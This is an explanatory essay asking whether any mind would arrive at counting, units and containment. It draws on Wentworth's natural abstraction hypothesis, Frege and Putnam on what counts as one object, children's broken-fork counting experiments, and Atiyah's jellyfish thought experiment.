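# Would any intelligence discover counting, size and containment?

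## What it would mean for the world to force a concept on every mind

People think in terms of one and many, more and less, inside and outside, full and empty. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about where such concepts come from, and artificial intelligence researchers have recently joined the debate. The structure of the world may force these concepts on any thinking creature, or they may depend on the creature's senses, size, needs and teachers. The answer may differ from one concept to the next, and it affects what humans could expect to share with an animal, a machine or an extraterrestrial.

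A shepherd who has no numbers wants to know each evening whether all his sheep are back. In the morning he drops a pebble into a bucket as each sheep leaves the fold. In the evening he takes a pebble out as each sheep returns, and when the bucket is empty he shuts the gate. David Chapman, who retells the story on his website Meaningness, traces it to a 1986 mathematics textbook and cites a related story from 1952 in which the shepherd tethers sheep to trees. He also proves that the method works. Let *s* be the number of sheep outside and *p* the number of pebbles in the bucket. At dawn both are zero. Each departure adds one to both and each return takes one from both, so *s* = *p* all day, and when the bucket is empty, no sheep are outside.

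The shepherd needs to know very little for this, and could not say whether he owns 37 sheep or 50. He relies on one-to-one matching, which means pairing the items in two collections. If no item is left over, the collections are equal in number, and he doesn't have to know what the number is. But he has to treat a sheep as one thing that remains one thing until evening. He also has to tell inside the fold from outside it, and an empty bucket from one with a pebble in it.

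Other minds in the same field might need less. A wolf cares whether any sheep is still out, but has no obvious use for the total. In the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), told Daniel Filan how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell keeps swimming while the concentration of sugar rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It distinguishes more from less in a limited sense, but it has no need for the concept of two.

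### Abstraction, convergence, concept and word

An abstraction here means a summary that keeps some information about a situation and drops the rest. The shepherd's bucket records how many sheep are out in the pasture, but not which ones, what colour they are or where they have wandered. In his conversation with Filan, Wentworth gave the example of a water bottle. It contains something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), yet six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Filan objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open, and Wentworth allowed a few more numbers.

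Convergence means that different minds arrive at the same concept without copying it from one another. The word comes from biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but much the same shape, because both have to move fast through water without using much energy. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay that takes its name from this comparison, adds that the shark's shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same sea without one and look nothing like sharks. A child who learns to count from her parents has not converged with them, because she copied the concept, and a computer program trained on human writing is doubtful evidence of convergence for the same reason.

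A concept is also different from a word. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of English and Chinese speakers, who have unrelated words for the horse but share one concept of it. In its opposite example, Greek astronomers for a time had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before recognising that both were Venus. The number of words people have is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts they have, and the shepherd's lack of a word for 37 does not settle what he understands.

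Definitions are not much better. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines plotting every bird as a point according to its features. Robins, sparrows and pigeons cluster together, with penguins and ostriches further out. He argues that people form the category by observing this cluster, and that a definition such as "feathered flying things" only directs a listener to the right region, which it can do even though penguins don't fly. He sets the distances between birds by how similar they look to humans, which limits how well his picture applies to other minds. But it still gives a usable idea of what having a concept involves. A mind has the concept "two" or "inside" if it sorts things and forms expectations accordingly, regardless of what it can say about them.

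### Four claims

Someone who declares that any intelligence would discover counting might mean any of these:

- (a) The facts hold whether or not anyone thinks them.
- (b) Every intelligence has the concept.
- (c) Every sufficiently capable and general intelligence acquires the concept.
- (d) Only minds of similar scale, senses and needs acquire it.

Claim (a) is about sheep and pebbles, not minds. Chapman, on Meaningness, imagines a woman walking past on her way to a fair with a bucket of 37 pebbles, while 37 sheep happen to be out. Her pebbles match the sheep exactly, and would even if nobody ever noticed. But her bucket isn't a reliable count of the sheep, because she doesn't add or remove pebbles as sheep pass through the gate. So a match can exist without anyone using it. Likewise, the fact that two and two make four everywhere does not imply that everyone must come to know it, though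 people often infer the second from the first. Radio waves from the sun also crossed the shepherd's field, and he had no concept of them.

A single intelligent creature without the concept would refute (b), so whether (b) is true depends on which creatures count as intelligent. If the bacterium counts, (b) is false for almost any concept, but if only humans count, (b) is no longer a claim about minds in general.

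Claim (c) concerns what minds reach as they become good at a wider range of tasks, so the bacterium is not a counterexample. But the claim would be true by definition if we refused to call a mind capable until it could count. To avoid this circularity, we have to judge capability by something else, such as how well the mind predicts events or achieves its goals in unfamiliar surroundings.

Claim (d) allows for convergence, but only locally. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) defends a position close to it. An *Umwelt* is the part of reality that a particular organism can sense, understand and act on. Bosch and colleagues argue that a bat and a bee represent the world alike where their ways of life overlap and differently where they do not, and that neither is more correct. They contrast this with a realist view, on which the world has one structure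 of its own and better minds come closer to it. They do not deny that all animals might share some representations, but they would explain these by overlapping needs rather than by progress towards one correct picture.

(a) and (d) can both be true. A tiger needs to know where the deer is but doesn't need to know about its particles, and the facts about those particles are still true.

The same claim also need not fit every concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that aliens under the same physics would discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. It suggests that containers, liquids and paths would be discovered only by aliens who also act in surroundings like ours and live at a similar scale, which for human thinking is about a metre, a second and a kilogram. This is a guess, since we have no aliens to check it against, but if it is right, the shepherd's counting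 falls under (c) and his bucket under (d).

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the recent discussion goes back to Wentworth's proposal in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021). It opens by stating that "our physical world abstracts well", in that for most systems, the information that matters far away is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" and so takes far fewer numbers to describe. Wentworth calls these low-dimensional summaries natural, meaning that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same" ones. A cognitive architecture is the general design of a mind, whether brain or machine.

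A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but a single number, the angle through which the gear has turned, is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth's other main example is a box of perfectly elastic balls. After enough collisions, knowing where each ball started doesn't help with prediction, and only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box are still useful. One of the founding examples therefore includes a count and the size of a container, although its description starts with the balls and the box already treated as separate things. In a set of slides, Wentworth adds that something like this must hold fairly often for science to work as it does.

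The proposal has three parts that can fail separately. The world might have no such compact summaries, it might have them but people might think in other terms, or people might use them but other minds might not. Wentworth thinks experiments should settle the first two parts. For the third, he hoped for theorems as well, and later results on "natural latents" give conditions under which two minds must share a concept.

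Wentworth's interest in the hypothesis was practical. People value trees, cars and other people, but have no preferences about the states of individual particles. To make a machine respect human values, researchers therefore need it to have those concepts, or need a way to translate them into the ones it has. If the hypothesis is true, they could expect to find familiar concepts inside an artificial neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections), which would, in his phrase, "dramatically simplify" alignment. He was not mainly concerned with number. In the interview with Filan, he separates mathematical abstractions, such as information, from physical ones, such as "water bottle", and suspects that the physical kind also requires a lot of data about this particular world. By that division, counting would seem to be mathematical and buckets physical.

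Wentworth also claims that the set of natural abstractions is discrete, or very nearly so. The shepherd could keep track of the number of his sheep or their total weight, but one can also define endless quantities in between, such as the number multiplied by the square root of the weight. If Wentworth is right, minds settle on a few separate points in that range, so two minds that both settle near "number" have the same concept rather than two slightly different ones. Minds can still differ in which concepts they have. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but if they acquire one, it will be the same as everyone else's.

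Discreteness would explain how children learn words so fast. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million bits, and every way of sorting them into "apple" and "not apple" is a possible meaning of the word. A learner who had to eliminate the wrong meanings one picture at a time would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Wentworth told Filan that babies need one or two. Something must therefore have narrowed the options beforehand. It could be a small stock of natural abstractions, or a bias that all human brains inherit and no other mind has, so we can't use the speed of human learning to decide between (c) and (d).

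Of the four claims, the hypothesis is closest to (c). Someone defending it made this explicit in a reply posted under the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, writing that a fully general mind needs nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment, while a weaker or narrower mind needs only some of them.

### Three tests: senses, goals and environment

The critical essay also supplies a way to examine any concept proposed as natural, which is to change one thing about the mind or its situation, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the concept still appears.

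Which concepts a mind forms depends partly on its senses. If two systems explore the same world with the same goals, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, only the first forms the concept "blue". By contrast, an animal can detect a solid obstacle by sight, echo, touch or whisker, as Bosch and colleagues point out. A mind may also acquire a concept later without sensing the thing directly, as humans did with infrared and radio waves once they had instruments. So the question should be whether a mind that lacks one sense can reach the concept by another route, and how capable it must be to do so.

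To isolate the effect of goals, *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a thought experiment about a game on a six-by-six grid of squares, each black or white, which a player can flip one at a time. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the four-by-four middle. Both have too little memory to store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares. The author expects the first player to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to form "rim" and "middle". Only the second player has any use for a difference between inner and outer, so the example bears directly on containment, but neither player has to count.

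Even on this reply, a lack of convergence between minds with different goals would be among the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, provided the goals require general ability. A game with 36 squares hardly requires it. Memory and processing power matter too. No amount of teaching will give a tarantula the concept "Bulgaria", but that failure reflects the tarantula's limited capability, which (c) already takes into account.

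A change of environment works differently, because both sides agree that it excuses a missing concept. Someone on an isolated island has no concept of a laptop computer, and nobody treats that as evidence about whether the world forces the concept on people who live with laptops. It would be surprising only if he moved to a city, used one for ten hours a day and still had no such concept. Changing the environment can show how much of the world has to stay the same for minds to form a concept. Some concepts need human company, while others need only surroundings of roughly human size. If a concept disappears only when the laws of physics change, the world forces it on minds about as firmly as it could force any concept. For counting, it is more revealing to keep the laws of physics and replace distinct objects, such as sheep, with mist.

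## Counting needs a unit: what makes something one thing

Any mind that counts needs some way of deciding what it treats as one thing, and different minds might decide differently. Sheep are easier to count than mist, but a shepherd who counts them by dropping pebbles in a bucket still has to decide what each pebble stands for. He could drop one for every animal, or one for every ewe together with her lambs. Both methods would give him a usable record, but with different numbers of pebbles for the same animals.

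### Number belongs to a concept

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege observed that if someone hands you a stone and asks for its weight, you know exactly what to find out. But if they hand you a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, you need to know whether they mean cards or complete packs. The same pile can be one pack and 52 cards, but it has only one weight, so number can't belong to the pile in the way that weight does.

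Frege answered that a statement of number is about a concept. "There are 52 cards here" means that 52 things fall under the concept "card in this pile". "There is one pack here" means that one thing falls under the concept "pack in this pile", so the two statements don't conflict. His account also makes sense of zero. Venus has no moons for zero to be a property of, but we do have the concept "moon of Venus", and nothing falls under it. When the shepherd finds his bucket empty, he learns that nothing falls under the concept "sheep outside the fold".

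People choose the concept, but not how many things fall under it. Frege thought that a botanist states a fact when she reports the number of a flower's petals, just as she does when she reports their colour. Even after choosing to count petals, she can miscount them.

Some concepts can't be used for counting. Anyone can divide a red cloth into as many red parts as they like, so the question of how many reds it contains has no answer. Frege therefore required a concept used for counting to separate its instances from one another and to rule out arbitrary division. "Letter in the word *three*" meets both conditions, and there are five such letters. "Syllable in the word *three*" also meets them, and there is only one, since no part of that syllable is itself a syllable.

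Philosophers call a concept of this sort, such as "sheep" or "fork", a sortal. A sortal also determines when we have the same thing again, which the shepherd needs to know to match the evening's sheep with the morning's. *Individuation of objects and events* (Wagner and Carey, 2003) compares several nouns that might apply to one animal. A calf and the cow it grows into are one individual. The cow still exists if it stops being a pet, but not if it dies, even though its body remains. One person who takes two flights, though, may count as two passengers.

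Halves cause trouble for any simple version of this picture. If there are two oranges on a table and Titus eats half of one, most people would say that one and a half oranges are left. But as von Götz points out in *Counting Partial Objects*, a philosophy thesis, the remaining half either is an orange or isn't, so there should be either two oranges or one. The kind of object also matters. Three top halves of oranges pass fairly easily as one and a half oranges, but three front halves of cars pass less easily as one and a half cars. Von Götz suggests that people count pieces by mentally merging them into wholes, with at most one partial object left over. Two orange tops make something close enough to an orange, but two car fronts don't make anything much like a car. If that is right, the sortal still supplies the unit, but using it requires some knowledge of oranges and cars.

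### Three objects or seven

The words "object" and "thing" give much less guidance than "orange" about what counts as one, even though they look like sortals. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used this to argue that even a complete description of a world may leave open how many objects it contains. Marvan (2016) sets out the argument in detail in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics*.

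Imagine a tiny world that consists of three individuals, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people would say that it contains three objects, and Putnam attributes this answer to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. His other character, the "Polish Logician", accepts mereology, a formal theory of parts and wholes that Stanisław Leśniewski developed. According to this logician, any two things have a sum, which is a further object with both of them as parts. He therefore finds these objects in the same world:

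*a*, *b*, *c*, *a* + *b*, *a* + *c*, *b* + *c*, *a* + *b* + *c*

The list has seven objects because each one corresponds to a selection from the three individuals. We can include or leave out each individual, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 selections, and we discard the one that leaves out everything. For a world of *n* individuals, the logician's total is 2ⁿ − 1.

Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to ask how many objects there really are before settling how to use the word "object". In a passage quoted in Raatikainen's *Putnam, Languages and Worlds* (2001), Putnam says that the method of counting depends on our choice, "but the answer does not thereby become a matter of convention". Someone who uses the word as Carnap does must say three, because in that usage there are three. Putnam called this conceptual relativity, the general view that the world allows more than one correct description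 and that these descriptions may list different objects.

The metaphysician Peter van Inwagen found the argument unintelligible. He treats "object" as the most general count noun, covering whatever there is. On that understanding, the sum of a cat and a dog either exists or doesn't, regardless of how we decide to use words. Marvan reports that van Inwagen compared declaring that such sums exist to declaring that a golden mountain exists, and that he denied there are any such sums.

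Defenders of Putnam can reply that each side can translate the other's claims. The formula 2ⁿ − 1 converts one count into the other. In an example from Marvan, *a* is red, *b* is black and *c* is not a mixture of the two. The Polish Logician says that there is an object that is partly red and partly black. Carnap denies this, but he can interpret it as the claim that one object is red and another is black, which he accepts. The logician, in turn, can pick out Carnap's three objects as the ones with no smaller objects as parts. Neither can predict anything about this world that the other can't.

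The translation makes the dispute easier to understand, but it doesn't show that sums exist. Raatikainen objects that Putnam confuses a language with a theory. A person can learn the whole vocabulary of parts and sums and then use it to deny that every two things have a sum. The Polish Logician needs an additional postulate to reach seven. Raatikainen considers this postulate doubtful and thinks science doesn't need it. Putnam's example of a lamp shows why people resist it. If the lamp's body with its bulb is already a lamp, and the body plus the detachable shade is another object, the room seems to contain two lamps.

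Frege's point holds whichever side is right about sums. "How many objects are there?" is a bad question unless the context supplies a unit. The answer to "How many individuals?" is three, and even someone who rejects sums can agree that there are seven ways to select one or more of them. So two minds can count the same scene differently without disagreeing about any fact in it.

A shepherd who counted every sum of sheep, meaning every combination of one or more, might still be worse off than one who counted single sheep. With 37 sheep, he would have 2³⁷ − 1 sums, or about 137 billion. He could still discover a missing sheep, since the total would fall by about half. But his totals would not add up in the usual way. Two flocks of three would have seven sums each, but together they would have 63, because sums overlap and each sheep is part of many of them. If the units don't overlap, each new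 unit adds exactly one to the total, so a shepherd can keep a record by dropping in one pebble at a time. This reason for preferring separate units doesn't depend on human psychology, but it leaves open whether to count sheep or legs.

### How children count a broken fork

Adults rarely notice that they are choosing a unit. Young children make the choice easier to see, because they often choose a different one.

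In experiments published in 1990, the psychologists Shipley and Shepperson asked children aged about three to six to count rows of objects that included a broken one. Shown four whole forks and a fifth in two pieces, many children counted six. According to Friel's linguistics thesis *That Doesn't Count* (2009), which summarises all eight experiments, 73% of the children in the first experiment counted every separate piece. The figure was 89% when the two pieces lay apart and 56% when they were in line. The children counted the same way whether they were asked to count "the forks" or "the things", though the wording did make a difference to adults.

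The children had not mistaken the pieces for two complete forks. Fletcher and Pine (2009), in *The robustness of preschool children's tendency to count discrete physical objects*, note that some of them asked why the fork was broken or remarked that the pieces belonged together. When Shipley and Shepperson pointed to the pieces and explained that they made one fork, the share of children who counted everything dropped from 67% to 38%. But some of those who changed their answer left out the broken fork and others counted something twice, so they had understood that the experimenter wanted a different answer but not how to get it.

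Fletcher and Pine found the error less often in their own tests, though it was still common. Half of 32 three- and four-year-olds made it with pictures, and 34% of 71 made it with plastic forks. Seeing a clumsy teddy bear appear to break the object didn't help, and neither did using an object that comes apart in ordinary life, like an ice cream and its cone. The researchers then showed 14 children who had made the error how to count the broken fork with a single sweep of the hand. Eight immediately gave the right number, but two or three days later four of them were counting the pieces again.

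Wagner and Carey showed pictures of split objects to 16 adults and to 16 children at each of the ages three, four and five. They recorded how often people treated the pieces of an object as one unit, averaged over questions about "forks" and questions about "things". The three-year-olds did so 19% of the time, the four-year-olds 11%, the five-year-olds 35% and the adults 90%. The differences among the children's age groups were not statistically significant. In this version even the adults largely ignored the noun, usually treating the pieces as one unit when asked about "things". Wagner and Carey suggest that the word "thing" has too little meaning to lead anyone to treat the pieces as separate units.

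The same children counted events in short animated films. In one film, a rabbit hops twice, hops into a hole, and then repeats the sequence, so it hops into the hole twice but moves six times. When asked about the goal ("hop into the hole"), adults almost always counted completed goals, while children did so 57% of the time. When asked about moving, both groups mostly counted the separate movements. Three-year-olds changed what they counted to match the wording as reliably as five-year-olds did. The children's preference for counting things separated in space or time therefore extends beyond forks to events, but a clear description can override it.

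A second experiment with three- and five-year-olds confirmed that they can be flexible about objects too. When Wagner and Carey asked for the number of wings or wheels, the five-year-olds made no errors and the three-year-olds only occasionally counted whole butterflies or bicycles instead. Collections were harder, and children asked to count families or piles counted the individual people or books 40% of the time. Giralt and Bloom (2000) had already found that three-year-olds identified, tracked and counted holes as well as they did objects. A hole has a boundary but no material of its own, so a child who can count holes doesn't need a solid object as a unit.

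In *Piecing together numerical language*, Brooks, Pogue and Barner (2011) investigated what four-year-olds accept as a unit when they have no better guide. Children treated pieces as units even when the task didn't involve counting aloud. If one character had two whole shoes and another had one shoe cut into three, children asked who had more shoes chose the character with the pieces nearly 80% of the time. When the researchers stuck two cups together, children still counted two cups, although the cups now formed a single object. When the researchers put two arbitrary pieces of a ball together, children counted one, even if they had previously counted the pieces as two. If the pieces had their own names, as a bicycle's wheels do, children left them out when counting bicycles. Brooks and colleagues conclude that being a separate object is sufficient for a child to count something, but not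 necessary, since a familiar noun can also supply the unit.

### Why a piece might count as one

Wagner and Carey trace the preference for separate pieces to a visual tracking system that they think infants and adults share. It can follow about three items at a time by their position and movement, and makes little use of what kind of things they are. Since this happens automatically, a child always has the separate pieces available as units, but needs a further step of thought to group them by kind. The children treated events such as hops in much the same way. This is evidence against another explanation Wagner and Carey considered, that children learn to count by touching one object after another and can't break the habit, because hops can't be counted by touch.

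Other researchers attribute the difference to language. Srinivasan, Chestnut, Li and Barner argued in 2013 that the word "fork" does not itself specify whether it includes half a fork. On this pragmatic explanation, adults reason that a speaker who wanted the pieces counted would have asked for "pieces of fork", whereas young children don't readily think of that alternative. In support of this, the researchers found that children who had first practised pointing to a "piece of sock" were less likely to count pieces as whole objects.

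Syrett and Aravind (2021), in *Context sensitivity and the semantics of count nouns*, objected that adults know all these phrases but still don't always exclude pieces. In one test, 32 adults saw pairs of characters, one with a whole object and the other with part of one, and accepted sentences such as "Both girls have a fork" 66% of the time. In another, adults asked to count spoons included broken ones less often when the instruction mentioned that the speaker was about to eat soup. Syrett and Aravind conclude that the meaning of "spoon" leaves the unit partly open for children and adults alike, and that adults are better at using the speaker's purpose to settle it. Their counting result depends on the damage looking natural. When they showed adults cleanly severed objects, as in the earlier studies, the adults either joined the pieces or ignored them.

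But purpose doesn't explain most of the difference between children and adults. *The role of pragmatic context in children's quantification of parts and wholes*, due to appear in *Developmental Psychology*, describes five experiments by Barner, Bryer, Mejia and Srinivasan. Mentioning the speaker's goal made both children and adults slightly less likely to count pieces, but a large gap remained. The gap was widest when the matching pieces lay together, so that they could have formed a whole. Adults were especially likely to see these as "parts", and so to think of the more precise request the speaker could have made, which supports the pragmatic explanation.

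Children may instead know that half a fork is not a fork, but have no other number to give it. *When and why parts count* describes an experiment in which the same people first judged whether the noun applied to a partial object and then counted the set. Adults often rejected the partial object, and counted it as at most a half. Children accepted it more often and gave it a higher value when counting, but some said that a piece was not a fork and still gave it a full count of one. That is hard to explain if their only difficulty is with the meaning of "fork". The proposed explanation is that they can't yet reason with fractions, so if they count a piece at all, they have to count it as one. Sanchez used the same kind of test in a 2024 thesis, *Gradability in Count Nouns*, and concluded that a loose use of nouns and an inability to reason with fractions may both contribute.

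The explanations are compatible, and probably no single one accounts for every result. The last is especially important for the shepherd's problem. Two minds could agree on what a whole sheep is and still report different totals, because only one of them has a number between zero and one.

### Furniture, string and sand

Languages also differ in how they present things for counting. English has count nouns, such as "cup", which combine directly with number words, and mass nouns, such as "mud", which need a unit like "lump" or "bucket". On one intuitive view, which Barner and Snedeker (2006) describe, a noun is a count noun if and only if it stands for individuals, and a mass noun if and only if it stands for nonindividuals.

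Infants seem to treat objects and substances differently long before they can speak. Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002) found that eight-month-olds kept track of one or two solid objects behind screens, but failed when the experimenters poured portions of sand there instead. Putting the sand in containers doesn't immediately solve the problem. In a 2001 study by Huntley-Fenner that Friel describes, preschoolers compared two cups of sand with three. They could tell which side had more cups but not which had more sand, so they were not yet using the cup as a unit for measuring what was inside.

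"Furniture" doesn't fit this division. It is a mass noun, since we don't say "three furnitures", but it refers to separate objects such as chairs and tables. In 2005, Barner and Snedeker tested such nouns by asking children and adults "Who has more?" about pairs of characters. One character had a few large items, and the other had a greater number of small items but less material in total. People judged "shoes" by number and "toothpaste" by amount. They also judged "furniture" by number, even though it is a mass noun.

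Some English words can be used as either count or mass nouns, and experiments with these words showed what the grammar contributes. When people were asked who had more *string*, they compared the amount of string, but when they were asked who had more *strings*, they compared the number of pieces. The objects were the same in both cases, so the grammar had changed the unit. With a count noun, listeners therefore compare individuals, while a mass noun allows either kind of comparison. *Lexical, syntactic, and pragmatic sources of countability*, a review chapter, draws the same conclusion from a wider range of experiments. In its model, the meaning of a mass noun determines the basis of comparison.

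The boundary between count and mass nouns also varies between languages. Rips and Hespos (2019), in *Concepts of objects and substances in language*, note that "dishes" is a count noun in English, while French speakers can call the same plates *la vaisselle*, a mass noun. They also discuss Mandarin, whose speakers ordinarily put a unit word between the number and the noun even for things like books, and Yudja, an indigenous language of Brazil whose speakers can combine number words directly with nouns for substances. A noun's grammar doesn't necessarily show how speakers see the thing it names. "Furniture" is a mass noun in English, but English speakers can easily see that furniture comes in pieces.

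For humans, then, the default unit is a bounded object that holds together, but language or purpose can replace it with a wing, a family or a hop. Other minds might start with a different unit. Most of the children in these experiments spoke English, and all had human eyes and brains. If Wagner and Carey are right about the tracking system, the preference could be peculiar to humans.

There is nevertheless a reason to expect other intelligences to have a similar tendency to treat each separate physical object as one thing. When pushed, half of a broken fork moves as one piece, separately from the other half. Any creature that has to grasp objects or get around them would benefit from treating each half as one thing, even if it had never seen cutlery. To count the halves together as one fork, it would have to know what forks are for. An alien shown the forks in Shipley and Shepperson's experiment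 might well count six, as the children did.

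## Whether a mind could live in a world with nothing to count

An alien looking at forks already has separate objects in front of it. To test whether counting depends on such objects, we have to imagine a mind that has never met any. The British mathematician Michael Atiyah described one in *Creation v Discovery* (1995), a book review for Times Higher Education. He imagines that intelligence had arisen in a vast, solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific instead of in humans. The jellyfish senses motion, temperature and pressure, and has experienced only the water around it. In this continuum, he writes, "the discrete would not arise and there would be nothing to count".

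The book under review was a dialogue between the biologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the mathematician Alain Connes, who believes that whole numbers and circles exist independently of any mind. Atiyah uses the jellyfish against Connes, but he thinks people create only the concepts of mathematics and discover the connections between them. In his view, people form the concept "two" by abstracting what all the pairs they have met have in common, much as they form the concept "chair". They can then discover that 3 × 5 = 5 × 3 by setting out 15 objects in a rectangle.

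He expected some readers to complain that the actual universe is full of objects, so an imaginary one is irrelevant. He thought that anyone who says this concedes that mathematics evolved from human experience. But the concept of number could depend on a world of objects without depending on anything peculiar to humans, since any animal of about the right size can bump into stones and fish.

The story also has two versions. In the review, the Pacific still contains fish, but the jellyfish never meets one. When Atiyah retold it in *Did we invent number theory?*, an interview recorded in 1997, he first imagined humans as gigantic pieces of protoplasm floating in a sea, and then a universe with no individual objects around them. Volume and pressure would be fundamental notions, but counting "would not be natural". An intelligent jellyfish in our own ocean that couldn't count would refute claim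 (b), that every intelligence has the concept. A universe without objects is a weaker test, because both sides already accept that a mind may lack a concept of something absent from its surroundings. The jellyfish would refute (c) only if it still lacked the concept however capable it became.

The economist Steven Landsburg thinks the story proves the opposite of what Atiyah wanted. In *Jellyfish Math*, a 2010 post on his blog The Big Questions, he points out that whatever the jellyfish knew, the earth would still have one moon and two magnetic poles, and 1729 would still be the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in more than one way (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). He argues that if an intelligent creature can be unaware that 1 + 1 = 2, then this is a truth and not an invention. That is a good defence of claim (a), that the facts hold whether or not anyone thinks them, but it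 doesn't support (b), since Landsburg agrees that the jellyfish might never learn to count. One of his readers noticed that even his examples need a unit, since the earth's two poles belong to a single magnetic field.

### Pulses and memories

Other critics deny that the jellyfish has nothing to count. *Atiyah's Jellyfish*, a page on the University of Otago's website, recommends watching a real one. It pulses, and if it could think, it could count its pulses. It could do this even though water is continuous, because pressure can rise and fall smoothly and still have separate peaks, as waves do. There would be no peaks only if the creature's sensations stayed constant, or changed in only one direction, for its whole life.

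More than thirty years before Atiyah's review, Jerome Rothstein worked through a similar case in *Wiggleworm Physics* (1962), an article in Physics Today. His worms are highly intelligent but have only touch, a sense of temperature and a kind of taste, and they live in cold black mud on the sea floor. A worm feels the swish of water, then the slither of ooze, then the shock of hitting a stone. Rothstein argues that the worm can single out such sensations, which can then be matched one-to-one with consecutive whole numbers.

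Rothstein defines the order of the worm's sensations using only memory. For a worm that forgets nothing, sensation B came between A and C if the worm at one time remembered only A, later A and B but not C, and finally all three. This puts the sensations in order but doesn't give them a definite number. Another sensation, such as a fish nipping the worm's tail, can always occur between two it has noted, and Rothstein admits that the choice of which events to number is arbitrary. The same evening might contain five sensations or fifty. Like the shepherd, the worm therefore has to choose a unit, and it needs events that resemble one another. Rothstein suggests its heartbeats, if it has a heart, or some other bodily cycle. A jellyfish could use its pulses in the same way.

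A jellyfish has pulses to count but may have no reason to count them, since it might swim all its life without needing to know whether it had just pulsed eight times or nine. So the pulses are a counterexample to Atiyah's statement that there would be nothing to count, but not to his later, more cautious remark that counting would not be natural.

Rothstein's worms have better reasons to count, because their mud contains pebbles, shells and other worms. Rothstein imagines them timing the fall of standard pebbles, building vessels out of shells and gas bubbles, and eventually inferring that the sun and stars exist. He sees no reason in principle why they couldn't, although it would be much harder for them than it was for us. This is fiction, but it is relevant to (c) because it describes how a mind with very poor senses could make up for them by experimenting, though Atiyah's jellyfish has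 none of the materials the worms use.

Could it manage by thought alone? In 2009 a reader of the website Normblog invented a jellyfish called Jelly von Neumann, who builds the numbers out of sets:

- 0 is the empty set, which has no members.
- 1 is {0}, the set whose only member is 0.
- 2 is {0, 1}.
- 3 is {0, 1, 2}, and so on without end.

*The mathematics of jellyfish leaves much to be desired* (2009), a reply on the blog Vukutu, objects that Jelly assumes most of what she claims to construct. She has to know what sets and members are, attach labels, pick out exactly the objects she wants, and decide whether the 0 inside one set is the same 0 that she put inside another. The objection is right that nobody could start this construction from an undivided continuum. Still, Jelly doesn't need any fish, only the ability to tell one of her thoughts from another and to repeat an operation on the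 result. It is hard to see how a creature that could do neither would be intelligent.

Atiyah mentions a more drastic case, a universe in which nothing changes. Without time, he says, there would be no causality, and so no logical implication or proof. But there would be no thought either, a point made in reply on the Otago page. Such a universe could contain two balls, but it could not contain a mind that fails to count them, because it could not contain any mind.

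### Arithmetic without the whole numbers

Suppose the jellyfish did develop a mathematics, but only of continuous quantities such as pressure. Louis Narens, in *Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (1997), describes a formal language that would suit such a mathematics. The language has symbols for addition, multiplication, "less than", 0 and 1, along with "all", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "equals". Its variables stand for real numbers, which include every point on a continuous line.

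A mind that used this language could write two as 1 + 1 and three as 1 + 1 + 1, and prove that two times three is six. It could add, multiply and compare any particular whole numbers. But no formula in the language means "*x* is a whole number". Any condition the language can express about a single quantity is met by a finite number of isolated points and unbroken stretches of the line, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many isolated points. The jellyfish could therefore calculate with 7 and 11 but could not ask whether there are infinitely many primes.

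Narens, a cognitive scientist, accepts that calculation may be important for advanced technology, but sees no reason why such technology should require the general concept of a whole number. He therefore warns against relying on prime numbers in messages to extraterrestrials. Humans get the general concept easily by thinking about the expressions 1, 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. He traces this ability to our awareness of the grammar of our languages.

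This gives Atiyah only limited support. The expressions consist of separate symbols, so any creature that wrote them down would have something to count. Narens has shown that a mind could have exact arithmetic for particular numbers without a concept of number in general, but not that it could do arithmetic without ever meeting anything discrete.

### What the world has to supply

Even a creature with sharp eyes needs a world that contains countable things. Many things in ours are awkward to count, such as clouds and gusts of wind. Stephen Wolfram, in *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?* (2021), says that countable things must last for a while, be fairly independent of one another, and be recognisably of the same kind. His example is black holes, which form, merge, evaporate and pull on one another, so they meet these conditions only approximately, but well enough to be counted. Sheep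 also meet them well enough. The condition of being the same kind applies to moments of time too, and we can count days because one day is enough like the next.

Wolfram, a computer scientist and physicist, uses cellular automata to show that a world might not meet these conditions. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells and a fixed rule that sets each cell's next colour according to the present colours of the cells around it. Wolfram prints each new row below the last, so the whole history forms one picture. He runs two rules from the same random row of 400 cells in five colours. One produces a pattern in which he can find nothing to count, while the other produces separate structures that aren't identical but are similar enough that someone might report "There are 11 objects".

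In another pair of pictures, the rule is the same and only the starting row differs. One picture contains separate structures that behave like particles, and the other contains none. So even simple, exact laws don't guarantee a world of countable things, and the laws that govern a field of sheep might also govern a universe containing only mist.

Wolfram concludes that nothing fundamental about the universe leads inevitably to numbers. In his models of physics, which remain speculative, the universe is at bottom a network of elements that is constantly being rewritten. He says numbers arise because observers like us sample only the features that are regular enough to predict, and experience them as a single sequence of moments. He expects that a very different mind could compute without numbers.

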